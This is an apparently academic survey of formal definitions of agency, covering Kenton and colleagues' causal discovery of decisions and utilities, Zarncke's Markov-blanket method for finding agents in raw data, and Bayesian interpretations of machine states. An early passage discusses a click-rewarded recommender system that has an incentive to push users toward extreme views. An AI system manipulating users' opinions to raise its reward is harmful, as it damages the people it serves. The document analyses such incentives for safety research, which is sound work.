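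The other test is whether the response vanishes when experimenters cut the effects of the supposed decision. The mouse's direction affects only its position. When the ice makes both sides equally likely, $2p-1$ is zero, and the mouse has no reason to prefer either direction, wherever the cheese tends to be. Its response to the cheese vanishes, so the mouse was adapting its direction because of the direction's effects.

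An arrow between mechanisms that passes both tests is a *terminal edge*. The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ is terminal, but the one from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ is not.

The second test is needed because a mechanism can respond to something even when no one is making a decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content to users. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and other researchers proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's opinions before seeing the recommendation. In their diagram, nothing led from the user's later opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change those opinions.

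Whether that is right depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers built it from records of past users' clicks, then a change in how people react to recommendations will also change its predictions. In the version with mechanisms, an arrow runs from how people's opinions change to how the model predicts clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to the way its recommendations influence people, which the original diagram could not show. The click predictions adapt too, but they fail the second test and so aren't a decision. They have no further effects in the diagram, so they still adapt when their effects are cut.

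### From experiments to decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues aim to produce a *game graph*, a diagram in which every variable is a decision, a utility or a matter of chance. Utilities are variables that an agent values for their own sake. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that DeepMind uses these diagrams to work out what incentives a training set-up creates before anyone trains the system. The diagrams only help if they are right, and researchers had often just assumed that they were.

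*Algorithm 1* finds the arrows. To learn whether $W$ directly causes $V$, experimenters fix every other variable, change $W$ from one value to another, and check whether the distribution of $V$ changes:

$$P(V \mid do(Y=y,\, W=w)) \ne P(V \mid do(Y=y,\, W=w')).$$

Here $Y$ stands for all the variables except $V$ and $W$. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if the two sides differ for at least one combination of $y$, $w$ and $w'$. They call this *leave-one-out* causal discovery, and it works even when variables influence each other in a loop. Fixing the other variables separates direct causes from indirect ones. For example, turning the mouse round changes its chance of getting the cheese, but its direction makes no difference once experimenters have fixed the square where it ends up. There is therefore no arrow from $D$ to $U$.

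The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 30 possible arrows, of which experimenters would find seven. One runs from direction to position, and another from position to cheese. Three connect each mechanism to its own variable. The last two run into the mouse's decision rule, one from the ice and one from the cheese. If experimenters find an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or a variable with more than one mechanism, the algorithm stops and reports an error, because the modeller has not sorted the variables properly.

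Next they run the two tests on every arrow between mechanisms. The first test requires the response to remain in at least one combination of settings. The second is stricter and requires the response to disappear in every combination.

*Algorithm 2* then uses the terminal edges to produce the game graph. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so the mouse's direction is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

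The all-zero reward function, which makes any behaviour optimal, is not a problem for this definition. A system with nothing to gain has no reason to adapt, so experimenters would find no terminal edges. But the experiments don't fully identify an agent's goal. A mouse that hated cheese would also change direction when the cheese moved, so its graph would be the same as that of a mouse that liked cheese.

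### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms work by starting from a game whose decisions, utilities and players are already settled. Their Theorem 1 states that experimenters who know none of this, and run Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2, will recover the game graph exactly. It needs five assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. Each agent's decisions affect things that the agent values, and causal paths join all its decisions and utilities into one group, separate from every other agent's.
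2. Whatever the experimenters change, every agent finds out about it and makes the best possible choice in every situation, given what the others do. Game theorists call this a *subgame perfect equilibrium*.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks among them in the same order of preference.
4. Only decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like.

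For a decision $D$ and a utility $U$ that it affects, the proof sets up a simple experiment inside the game. By the fifth assumption, experimenters can make each variable on the path from $D$ to $U$ copy the one before it, so that $U$ equals $D$, while everything else ignores $D$. The agent then chooses 1. If they reverse the last step, so that $U$ equals $1-D$, the agent switches to 0. It still switches if they cut $U$'s effects, because it values $U$ itself, but not if they cut $D$'s effects, because all options are then equally good and it sticks to its usual order. The arrow is therefore terminal, as it should be. If a variable is not a utility, changing it after its effects are cut can't make any agent better or worse off, so no agent responds.

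Without the third assumption, the result would be wrong. A mouse might go right on rough ice and left on slippery ice whenever the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, though this habit doesn't change its chance of getting the cheese. Experimenters would see that the mouse's position still depends on the ice even when position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and they could mistake its position for something it values.

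The fourth assumption is harder to accept, because it rules out the possibility that something other than a decision passes both tests. Kenton and colleagues present it as a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. Anyone who takes the two tests as the definition of a decision can accept it, but a sceptic who thinks that some things adapt in this way without being agents will reject it. The theorem gives the sceptic no reason to reconsider, since its proof depends on this assumption.

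Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive in practice. It fails when two agents share a utility, or when an agent can get what it wants only by influencing another's policy. Suppose a diner chooses how much to tip, which affects only the waiter if we ignore the cost to the diner, and the waiter chooses how attentive to be, which affects them both. If the waiter's policy is fixed, every tip is equally good for the diner, so the diner's choice never responds to anything. Algorithm 2 will therefore label both the tip and the diner's enjoyment as chance. But a diner known for tipping well may get better service, because the waiter adapts to the diner's policy.

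Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe the kind of reasoning that such a diner would need. Under *first-mover rationality*, an agent chooses a policy on the assumption that the others will adapt to it. Under *best-response rationality*, it takes the others' policies as given. Jørgensen and colleagues build the choice between them into the definition of an agent. A mechanism $\tilde S$ is an agent relative to a utility function and a conception of rationality $\mathcal R$ if

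$$F_{\tilde S}(\tilde c) \in \mathcal R_{\tilde S}(\tilde c) \quad \text{for every } \tilde c,$$

where $\tilde c$ is a setting of all the other mechanisms, $F_{\tilde S}(\tilde c)$ is the policy that the system actually adopts in that setting, and $\mathcal R_{\tilde S}(\tilde c)$ is the set of policies that would be rational there. Since everything satisfies this for a constant utility function under best-response rationality, they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings.

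When the five assumptions fail, Algorithm 2 will still find a decision if much weaker conditions hold. The model has to include the utility, or at least something on the causal path to it. That variable has to matter enough to the agent that changing its mechanism affects what the agent does. Experimenters have to be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent has to be able to learn about them and respond. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 60 per cent of the time would meet these conditions. But experimenters lose the guarantee against false positives, so a variable the algorithm identifies as a decision may not be one.

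### Three modellers and a thermometer

Both algorithms start from a list of variables that somebody has to write, and Kenton and colleagues show that the labels depend on this list. The mouse's position becomes the utility when the cheese is left out of the model, and when a decision is left out, the variables it affects are labelled as decisions. For instance, in a model without the mouse's direction, $\tilde X$ stands for how often the mouse ends up on the right, rather than for the ice. The mouse ends up there 75 per cent of the time when the cheese is mostly on the right and 25 per cent when it is mostly on the left. Its position now adapts to the cheese, so the position is labelled as the decision.

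In their fullest example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects which thermometer gets made, and the thermometer affects whether the reading is correct. Three people model this process.

The first modeller includes all three variables and finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if thermometer builders read blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. Only the response to the scale is terminal, so the blueprint is a decision and its purpose is a correct reading.

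The second modeller isn't interested in blueprints, so he includes only the thermometer and whether its reading is correct. He finds that changing the scale would have led to a slightly different thermometer. In his model the thermometer is the decision, and a correct reading is again the utility.

The third modeller includes the blueprint and the thermometer but leaves out whether the reading is correct. She finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer is the utility.

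| Modeller | Variables | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Second | Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Third | Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a matter of chance in one model, a decision in another and a goal in the third. Kenton and colleagues argue that the models don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the first two. It is the way builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer in the first model, and which thermometers get made in the second, which has no blueprint. Each answer also matches something people ordinarily say, such as that somebody decided to make this kind of thermometer, or that the designer chose a blueprint that would produce it.

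All three modellers find an agent and disagree only about what it decides and what it wants. Abel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Kenton and colleagues' work, that two plausible choices of variables can lead to opposite answers about whether there is an agent at all. The thermometer example doesn't establish this as it stands, but a fourth modeller who recorded only the blueprint and the weather on the day the designer drew it would find no agent, because her model includes nothing that the blueprint affects. This supports Abel and colleagues only if her choice of variables is plausible.

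Kenton and colleagues give advice that rules out some choices of variables. The variables should include the things that an agent might influence or value. It should be clear how to measure and change each variable, including the mechanisms. The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should be logically incompatible with a value of another. For example, "the mouse is on the left" and "the mouse is on the right" can't be separate variables, because nobody could set both to true.

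The last rule causes difficulties when several agents care about the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents, one of whom wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other as few as possible. If each has its own utility variable, the two variables are related logically rather than causally. They therefore take utilities out of the diagram and treat them as functions of the variables in it, so that both agents' utilities can depend on the number of bicycles in different ways.

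Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, describing a system with coarser variables can't create an agent out of parts that never adapt. The coarse model must summarise the detailed one faithfully, which means that interventions have matching results in both and experimenters can bring about every setting of the coarse mechanisms by some change to the detailed ones. If none of the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse variable responds to any other mechanism, and the summary doesn't lump together different values of that variable's causes, then the variable cannot be a non-trivial agent. A modeller may still lose sight of an agent by using coarser variables.

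### Running the experiments

Leave-one-out discovery takes many experiments. If each of the mouse example's six variables had only two settings, experimenters would have 32 ways to fix the other five for each variable under study, or 192 experiments in all. With 20 variables, they would have more than ten million. They can stop looking for an arrow as soon as they see one difference, but to rule an arrow out they have to try every combination. When they study a decision rule, they also have to wait for the system to finish learning in each experiment.

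Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that $\log_2(N)+1$ experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among $N$ variables if experimenters can randomise any number of them at once. For 1,024 variables that is 11 experiments, although each one needs enough trials to reveal the dependencies. The result also assumes no hidden variables and no feedback loops. Kenton and colleagues already assume that the object-level variables contain no loops, so the method could help there, but mechanisms often form loops because two players' policies can each depend on the other's. Methods for models with loops also exist, but the faster ones usually need stronger assumptions.

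Another reply is that nobody needs to run all the experiments. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run, but they also recommend it for thought experiments. Everitt, a co-author, defended this second use in the comments on their post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He argued that the method's main value is conceptual, because knowing which experiment would settle a question makes the question clearer even if nobody can run it. The recommender example supports his argument, since researchers could find the missing arrow just by asking what would happen to the predictions if people reacted differently.

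Perfect equilibrium play is an even less realistic demand, since people and animals rarely work out the best response to everything, but the experiments themselves don't require players to reach an equilibrium together. When experimenters study one decision rule, they fix all the others. For example, two people might want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other football. This game has three equilibria, and game theory doesn't determine which one they will reach. If experimenters fix one person's policy at "go to the opera", the other only has to see that the opera is the better choice. The practical difficulty is that somebody must be able to dictate the first person's policy and tell the second person what it is.

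Agents may also settle for any policy within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best one, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* allows. In the mouse example, a mouse that goes right with probability $r$ gets the cheese with probability $0.3 + 0.4r$. With a margin of 0.1, it must go right at least 75 per cent of the time, and at most 25 per cent of the time after the cheese moves, so experimenters are certain to see a response. With a margin of 0.2 or more, the mouse could toss a coin in both cases, and they might see no response. Experimenters can make the mouse's choice matter more by removing the ice and putting the cheese always on one side or always on the other, which guarantees a response for any margin below 0.5. Kenton and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for agents that optimise exactly, but this kind of reasoning suggests that the method would often work for agents that don't.

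Formally, an arrow requires only that two probabilities differ, however slightly. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the definition for giving only a yes or no answer. Under this definition, a mouse that goes right 51 per cent of the time when the cheese is on the right, and 49 per cent when it is on the left, is as much an agent as one that always goes to the cheese. In practice, experimenters would need roughly 10,000 rounds in each condition to detect such a small difference reliably, and they would have to decide how small a difference to look for. That decision becomes part of the frame, along with the choice of variables.

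MacDermott and colleagues' other criticism is that somebody has to sort the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms by hand. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, made a similar point in the comments on the Alignment Forum. He thought the definition worked well for models in which the variables were already sorted, but saw no way to sort them for a physical system. The sorting can change whether a system counts as an agent. For example, a mouse might see both the cheese and the state of the ice in each round and decide which way to go without remembering earlier rounds. If what it sees counts as object-level, the mouse follows one fixed rule, so it is not an agent. If the ice and the cheese in each round count as mechanisms, the mouse's direction adapts to them and stops adapting when the direction makes no difference, so the mouse is an agent.

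Everitt replied that the example of the program pulling levers gives a natural way to sort the variables. In a repeated game, a modeller who knows the object-level variables can derive the mechanisms by treating whatever stays the same from round to round as a mechanism. This works well when the rounds are obvious, as they are for a program that pulls one lever at a time. For an animal in a field, the modeller also has to choose how long a round lasts. An animal that changes its route halfway through the morning has adapted its policy if a round is a single step, but if a round is a whole day, the change may be just one output of a fixed policy.

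## Zarncke: an agent is a bounded cluster of variables found in raw data

Zarncke asks whether a program could find the agents in raw data. This starts earlier than the work of Orseau and colleagues, who begin with a system that somebody has already picked out, and Kenton and colleagues, who begin with a list of variables that have names and meanings. For example, a researcher might have a recording of a simulated village, stored as several hundred columns of numbers without headings. Some columns may describe villagers and others the weather, but she doesn't know which, or whether there are any villagers at all.

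He wants this because human instincts about agency are unreliable. Our ancestors saw intentions in nature where there were none, and people today might miss an agent that has no single body, which he thinks is the more dangerous mistake. Zarncke published the proposal on the forum LessWrong on 22 December 2025, with links to his code and a dense technical write-up. The Foresight Institute's 2026 entry on the project, *Gunnar Zarncke*, adds that regulators could use such a method to detect agents without relying on what their designers say about them.

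### The blanket condition

Zarncke takes a candidate agent and sorts every variable at time $t$ into four sets:

| Set | Contents | In the case of a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| $S_t$, sensory | Inputs | The temperature reading |
| $A_t$, active | Outputs | The command to the heater |
| $I_t$, internal | The rest of the inside | A timer that prevents rapid switching |
| $E_t$, external | Everything else | The room, the weather |

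A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Here the sensory and active variables form the blanket. Zarncke takes the exact condition from *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), by Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues:

$$P(I_{t+1},E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)=P(I_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)\;P(E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t).$$

If the condition holds, someone who knows the current state of the inside and the boundary can't predict the inside's next state any better by also learning what the outside does next. For example, if you know the thermostat's reading, command and timer, hearing that it is about to rain doesn't help you predict the timer's next value.

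No real object satisfies the condition exactly. Zarncke says that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit on how far any influence can have travelled. He therefore measures how badly a boundary fails, using *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

$$\mathrm{MI}(I_{t+1};E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(I_{t+1},E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)}{P(I_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)\,P(E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)}\right].$$

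This is zero when the condition holds. Zarncke accepts a boundary if the leftover information is at most a tolerance, $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the error rate in Orseau and colleagues' calculation). He also argues that boundaries must leak, because otherwise an agent couldn't learn about its environment. That argument is weaker, since an agent can learn through its sensory variables without violating the condition.

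### A coin that drives both sides

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step. One step later, a switch inside a robot and a lamp across the room both show the result. The switch and the lamp don't affect each other, and the robot's current state doesn't help predict the next toss.

If nobody records the coin, the lamp's next state reveals the switch's next state completely. Both show heads half the time and both show tails half the time, whereas if they were independent each of the four combinations would have a probability of 1/4. The leftover information is

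$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1\text{ bit},$$

and the robot fails the test for any tolerance below that. Now suppose someone records the coin, and it counts as one of the robot's sensory variables. The current toss fixes the next state of both the switch and the lamp, so neither reveals anything further about the other. The leftover information falls to 0 and the robot passes.

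Recording the coin isn't enough if it counts as an external variable, because the condition then no longer takes the current toss as known, and the leftover information is 1 bit again. Zarncke warns that any overlooked common cause can lead to mistaken boundaries. He is mainly concerned about agents built on large language models, which may run on several computers and depend on human operators.

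The tolerance matters when the connection is noisy. If the lamp shows the wrong result 40 per cent of the time, the leftover information without the coin is only 0.03 bits. An observer with a tolerance of 0.05 bits would find a boundary around the robot, while one with a tolerance of 0.01 bits would not. Zarncke suggests choosing the tolerance that best predicts internal variables from external ones, but he doesn't work out how in the post.

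The result can also depend on when the recording starts and stops. Suppose the coin is tossed only once a month, and a researcher takes daily readings for two weeks between tosses. The switch and the lamp never change, so the leftover information is 0. Over many years of daily readings it would be about 0.12 bits, because the switch's position today usually predicts its position tomorrow, but not the effect of a new toss. Zarncke wanted to assume as little as possible, and his method works without names, but whether the robot is a separate agent still depends on which variables someone recorded, how much leftover information they tolerate and how long they watched.

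### From columns of numbers to a list of agents

Zarncke's program takes a raw dataset and goes through five steps:

1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into $N$ clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether the clusters satisfy the blanket condition within the tolerance.
4. If they fail, reduce $N$ and go back to step 2.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything else as external.

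The grouping in step 2 uses a standard method that starts with every variable on its own and keeps merging the most closely related groups. Without some such shortcut, the program would have to consider every way of sorting the variables. With only 20 variables and four sets there are 4²⁰ ways, or about a trillion. (Step 3 presumably needs a provisional sorting too, since the condition refers to sensory and active variables that the program only assigns in step 5.)

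Under step 4, each time the test fails, the program looks for fewer and therefore generally larger agents. If only one cluster remains, nothing is outside it, so the condition is satisfied automatically. A stricter observer will therefore tend to find fewer, larger agents, and the strictest may conclude that the whole dataset is one agent. In the coin example, the program would probably put the switch and the lamp in the same cluster from the start, because they share a full bit of information.

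Zarncke tested the program on simulated data from a chosen number of simple controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers interacted or used the same resources, the program quickly merged them into one agent (as it did with identical solar panels that never interacted). He thinks this makes sense under a strict blanket condition, because the controllers are not independent. But he adds that the useful boundary of an agent is wherever it can have an effective policy from inputs to outputs. The program doesn't test for this criterion, which is closer to what Orseau and colleagues assume at the outset.

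The program also misclassified variables that rarely changed. Zarncke dealt with this by rewriting the controllers so that they had no rare states, thereby adapting the test data to suit the method. He says a practical version should flag such variables instead. The problem is serious because some agents spend most of their time waiting. A smoke alarm's siren may stay silent for years, and a month's recording would give the program no basis for keeping it in the data, let alone identifying it as an output.

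Small samples cause errors even when every variable is active. Estimates of mutual information are slightly too high on average, because random coincidences in the data look like dependence. For two independent yes-or-no variables, with six more yes-or-no variables held fixed, the error is about 0.05 bits for 1,000 observations, according to a standard approximation. A valid boundary would then often fail a test with a tolerance of 0.03 bits. With 10,000 observations the error would be about 0.005 bits, but a longer recording also gives the agents more time to change. Zarncke notes that an agent might change its policy in response to the attempt to discover it.

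He reports no error rates in the post, and says plainly that the method doesn't yet discover agents in real-world data.

### Agents that move

A fixed set of columns can't track something that moves. If the columns are the pixels of a video, a bird crossing the screen occupies different pixels in every frame, so no fixed group of pixels is the bird. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) claimed that attempts to represent agents' boundaries by Markov blankets were doomed, using a similar argument that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A blanket in the usual sense is a set of variables in a model, and we can't say which variables those are if we don't know in advance where the agent will be.

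Demski withdrew the claim after another researcher, John Wentworth, replied that Demski was defining blankets too narrowly. A blanket can be any quantity that makes one group of variables independent of another, including one calculated from many pixels at once. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that Zarncke lists as related, makes the same defence but concedes that movement is tricky to handle and that they have no full answer.

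Zarncke proposes looking for boundaries among *invariants*, features that stay the same while the agent moves, such as the bird's shape. He hopes that existing methods for picking out objects in images can supply them. But he admits that the invariants may depend on what the agents do, in which case a program couldn't find the invariants first and the agents afterwards.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which appeared ten months before Zarncke's post, takes a more direct approach. Its algorithm labels each small element of a system as, for example, internal, blanket or external, and the labels can change over time. An element can't go straight from internal to external, so a molecule leaving a cell would have to count as part of the boundary on its way out. The paper notes that finding blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves, so no known method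 is fast in every case, and the algorithm finds approximate answers. Zarncke wrote that he knew of no implementation that used blankets to find agents. This algorithm comes close, but it finds objects rather than agents, and sorts them into types by how their boundaries behave.

### Memory and goals

Zarncke's code stops once it has sorted the variables. He also proposes several measures of what goes on inside an agent, but he has not implemented them.

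An internal variable $m$ counts as memory if its past helps to predict the agent's next internal state, beyond what the agent's other current variables already reveal:

$$\Delta_m(k)=\mathrm{MI}(m_{t-k};\,I_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,I_t\setminus\{m\}).$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps into the past. Zarncke cautions that a variable may look like memory merely because it changes slowly. In the formula, the next internal state includes the next value of $m$ itself, so a yes-or-no variable that flips once in a thousand steps can score nearly 1 bit without affecting anything else in the system.

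For goals, he uses inverse reinforcement learning, and looks for the reward function $R$ that best explains the agent's outputs given its internal states:

$$\hat R=\arg\max_R\;P(\{A_t\}\mid\{I_t\},R)\,P(R).$$

This reintroduces the observer's prior, $P(R)$. Zarncke expects it to be less arbitrary here than elsewhere, arguing that physical pressures favour simpler policies in most environments of interest. That may be true of animals, since a larger brain uses more energy, but it is less obvious for a program that someone wrote by hand.

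The formula also lacks Orseau and colleagues' comparison with devices. Some reward function nearly always fits best, so the formula would assign a goal to a cluster of solar panels just as it would to a mouse.

Zarncke also wants to detect whether one agent models another, by checking whether the first agent's memory predicts the second's actions. He then proposes an index of cooperation, $\kappa = bp\rho/c$, where $b$ is the benefit to one agent per bit it learns about the other's action, $c$ is the other's cost per bit disclosed, $p$ is the probability that the cooperative act reaches the first agent's sensors, and $\rho$ is how much information the two agents share. Cooperation should be favoured when $\kappa$ is above 1. The index generalises Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, in which animals help relatives if the benefit, weighted by relatedness, exceeds the cost. Computing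 $\kappa$ requires the agents' reward functions, so the index can be no more reliable than the inferred goals.

### Whether a boundary is enough

The measures of goals are still a proposal, so the program finds only clusters with boundaries. Kirchhoff and colleagues, whose condition Zarncke uses, were willing to regard any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, objects that a rock also has a clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than any animal's.

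Zarncke's program would probably discard the rock in step 1, because it hardly changes. A pendulum clock in a sealed glass case is harder to exclude. It moves constantly, its next state depends almost entirely on its current one, and the weather outside the case provides almost no information about it. It would pass the blanket test more easily than most animals. The post on rocks discusses requiring an agent to exchange a moderate amount of information with its surroundings, which would rule out the clock. But its author isn't satisfied with this idea, and someone would have to choose the limits of "moderate".

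A commenter on that post suggests hitting things with a hammer as a test for agency. A broken rock is gone, but an injured person usually survives, because people act to stay in states in which they can live. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) offers a way to make this idea exact. According to the summary in *Looking for papers on general formalizations of agency*, one would search for the division between system and environment in which the system has a high concentration of the information it needs to keep existing. Both suggestions fit living things well. But a chess program does nothing to keep itself running, so requiring self-maintenance excludes one of Dennett's standard examples.

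In the later post *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* (18 February 2026), Zarncke asks whether a market could be an agent, since a price cap often leads to queues, lower quality and side payments instead of simply lowering the price. He rejects explicit goals as a criterion because we attribute agency to animals that lack them. Instead he asks whether the system persists and adapts, whether its past affects its later behaviour in ways that no single participant accounts for, whether different interventions provoke different responses, and whether it recovers from disruption. These criteria do not include a boundary. He has no confident answer about markets, and the post contains no new simulations.

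### Blankets in the model and boundaries in the world

The idea that Markov blankets mark out agents comes largely from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His *free energy principle* treats living things as systems that keep existing by minimising a measure of how poorly they predict their sensations. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that Friston's followers confuse a statistical tool with a physical boundary.

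Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988. In a version of his standard example, a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once these four variables are known, a phone call from a neighbour who heard the alarm gives no further information about whether anything moved. The surge belongs to the blanket because an alarm without a surge points to movement. The blanket is the set of variables worth knowing about in this model, not a physical boundary around the movement.

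Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* gave blankets a more physical role. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles, recorded which ones affected each other electrochemically, and labelled the eight most densely connected as internal. The particles in their blanket formed a ring around them that resembled a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Friston had to choose the number eight, and that he left the Newtonian forces between the particles out of the record without explaining why. They add that one should expect a ring when forces are short-range and particles are densely packed.

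They also show that a blanket can put an agent's boundary in the wrong place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and the patient's brain can influence those neurons too. If the brain's command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons it affects and anything else that affects them, so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal creates the same problem at the leg, because someone else could push it.

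Zarncke's version of the condition avoids this difficulty, at least if the recorded internal variables contain everything in the patient's past that affects the next command. It requires the next states of the inside and the outside to be independent given the current states, and the hammer can remain outside without violating this requirement.

Their broader objection does apply to him. A blanket exists only relative to a set of variables and the dependencies among them, and the data limit which variables a scientist can use. For instance, a brain scanner that can't distinguish individual neurons will never reveal a boundary around one. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect an agent's boundary this way without further assumptions. The clusters Zarncke's program finds are first of all features of a dataset, though he hopes his approach can ground talk of agents and goals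 in physics.

The philosopher Andy Clark had already accepted part of this in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, where he argues that in living things the Markov property picks out neither a single boundary nor a fixed one. He welcomes the result because he thinks minds can extend into bodies and tools. A defender of blankets can add that most scientific methods need extra assumptions, and that there can be good reasons for them. This is a fair defense of using blankets to find a boundary that is useful for a particular purpose, but the boundary still doesn't come from the data alone.

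The commentary *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further, arguing that even if we accept Friston's blankets as a separate idea from Pearl's, they can't do what his followers expect. It was one of 35 commentaries. Bruineberg and colleagues' response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), again criticises the indiscriminate use of blankets.

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, tries to make the choice of description less arbitrary by recommending that we look for blankets at the scale where causes determine their effects most sharply. It measures this with *effective information*, the mutual information between a system's current and next states when every current state is equally likely. Suppose a system has four states, and from any of the first three it moves at random to one of those three, while from the fourth it stays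 where it is. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states into one, the system always stays in its current state and its effective information rises to 1 bit, so the coarser description is better by this measure.

The draft argues that for systems shaped by natural selection, the best scale is also the one at which blankets form, but contains no experiments to test this. The calculation also starts from a table of states that somebody has to draw up. If the table for Friston's soup leaves out the Newtonian forces, they will be missing at every scale.

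## Virgo, Biehl and McGregor: an agent is a system together with an interpretation of it

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor assume that a system's boundary is already settled and its inner workings are fully known. They ask whether an observer can consistently treat the system's internal states as beliefs, and whether its outputs make sense given those beliefs and some goal.

In an earlier attempt to define agency from an observer's point of view, *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) imagine a passive observer with limited memory who watches one sequence of events. An *apparent action* occurs when the same observation, with the observer in the same memory state, is followed by something different the second time. The observer then suspects a hidden mechanism. The extent of apparent action is the conditional entropy $H(S'\mid S,M)$, the observer's average uncertainty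 in bits about the next observation $S'$, given the current observation $S$ and memory state $M$. If a lamp repeats the sequence red, green, red, blue, an observer with no memory cannot tell whether green or blue will follow red, and the measure is half a bit. For an observer who remembers the previous colour, it is zero.

*Apparent goal-directedness* is the number of bits that a compression program such as gzip saves on the whole sequence. Biehl and Polani look for systems that both appear to act and appear goal-directed. A speck of dust jostled by molecules appears to act, but its path has almost no pattern. A thrown ball follows a patterned path but doesn't appear to act to an observer who remembers where it was a moment ago. A thief trying combinations on a safe has both features, because each attempt starts from the same position and he never repeats a combination. The weakness of this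 approach is that an observer with a perfect memory is never in the same memory state twice, so nothing appears to act to them.

### Reading states as beliefs

In 2021, Virgo and colleagues studied how to interpret a system's internal states. Their *machine* has a set of internal states and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the input. An observer interprets the machine by supplying two things that are not in it. The first is a model of a hidden world, $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$, which gives the probability that the world moves from state $h$ to $h'$ and sends the machine the input $s$. The second is an *interpretation map* $\psi$, which assigns a belief to every internal state, so that $\psi(h\mid m)$ is the probability that a machine in state $m$ is interpreted as assigning to $h$.

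The interpretation is *consistent* if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever the machine can go from $m$ to $m'$ on receiving $s$, the belief attached to $m'$ must be

$$\psi(h'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_h \psi(h\mid m)\,\kappa(h',s\mid h)}{\sum_{h,h''}\psi(h\mid m)\,\kappa(h'',s\mid h)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the machine supposedly gave to the input before receiving it. If that is zero, the input is *subjectively impossible*. Bayes' rule then doesn't determine a new belief, so the machine may go to any state.

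One of their examples is a machine with three states that receives the results of tossing a coin with either two heads or two tails. It starts in a state called "undecided", which the observer interprets as even odds between the two kinds of coin. Heads sends it to a state that the observer interprets as certainty that the coin has two heads, and tails sends it to a state interpreted as certainty that the coin has two tails. If the machine is in the two-heads state, another heads leaves it there. Tails would be subjectively impossible in that state, so it doesn't matter how the machine would respond.

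The machine described earlier, which stores the number of heads minus the number of tails, has infinitely many states. If the two candidate coins land heads 75 and 25 per cent of the time, each head triples the odds on the first coin and each tail divides them by three. A stored value of $k$ therefore represents a belief of $1/(1+3^{-k})$ in the first coin. (The formula that Virgo and colleagues print has the signs reversed and an extra factor of 2, so its probabilities add up to one half.)

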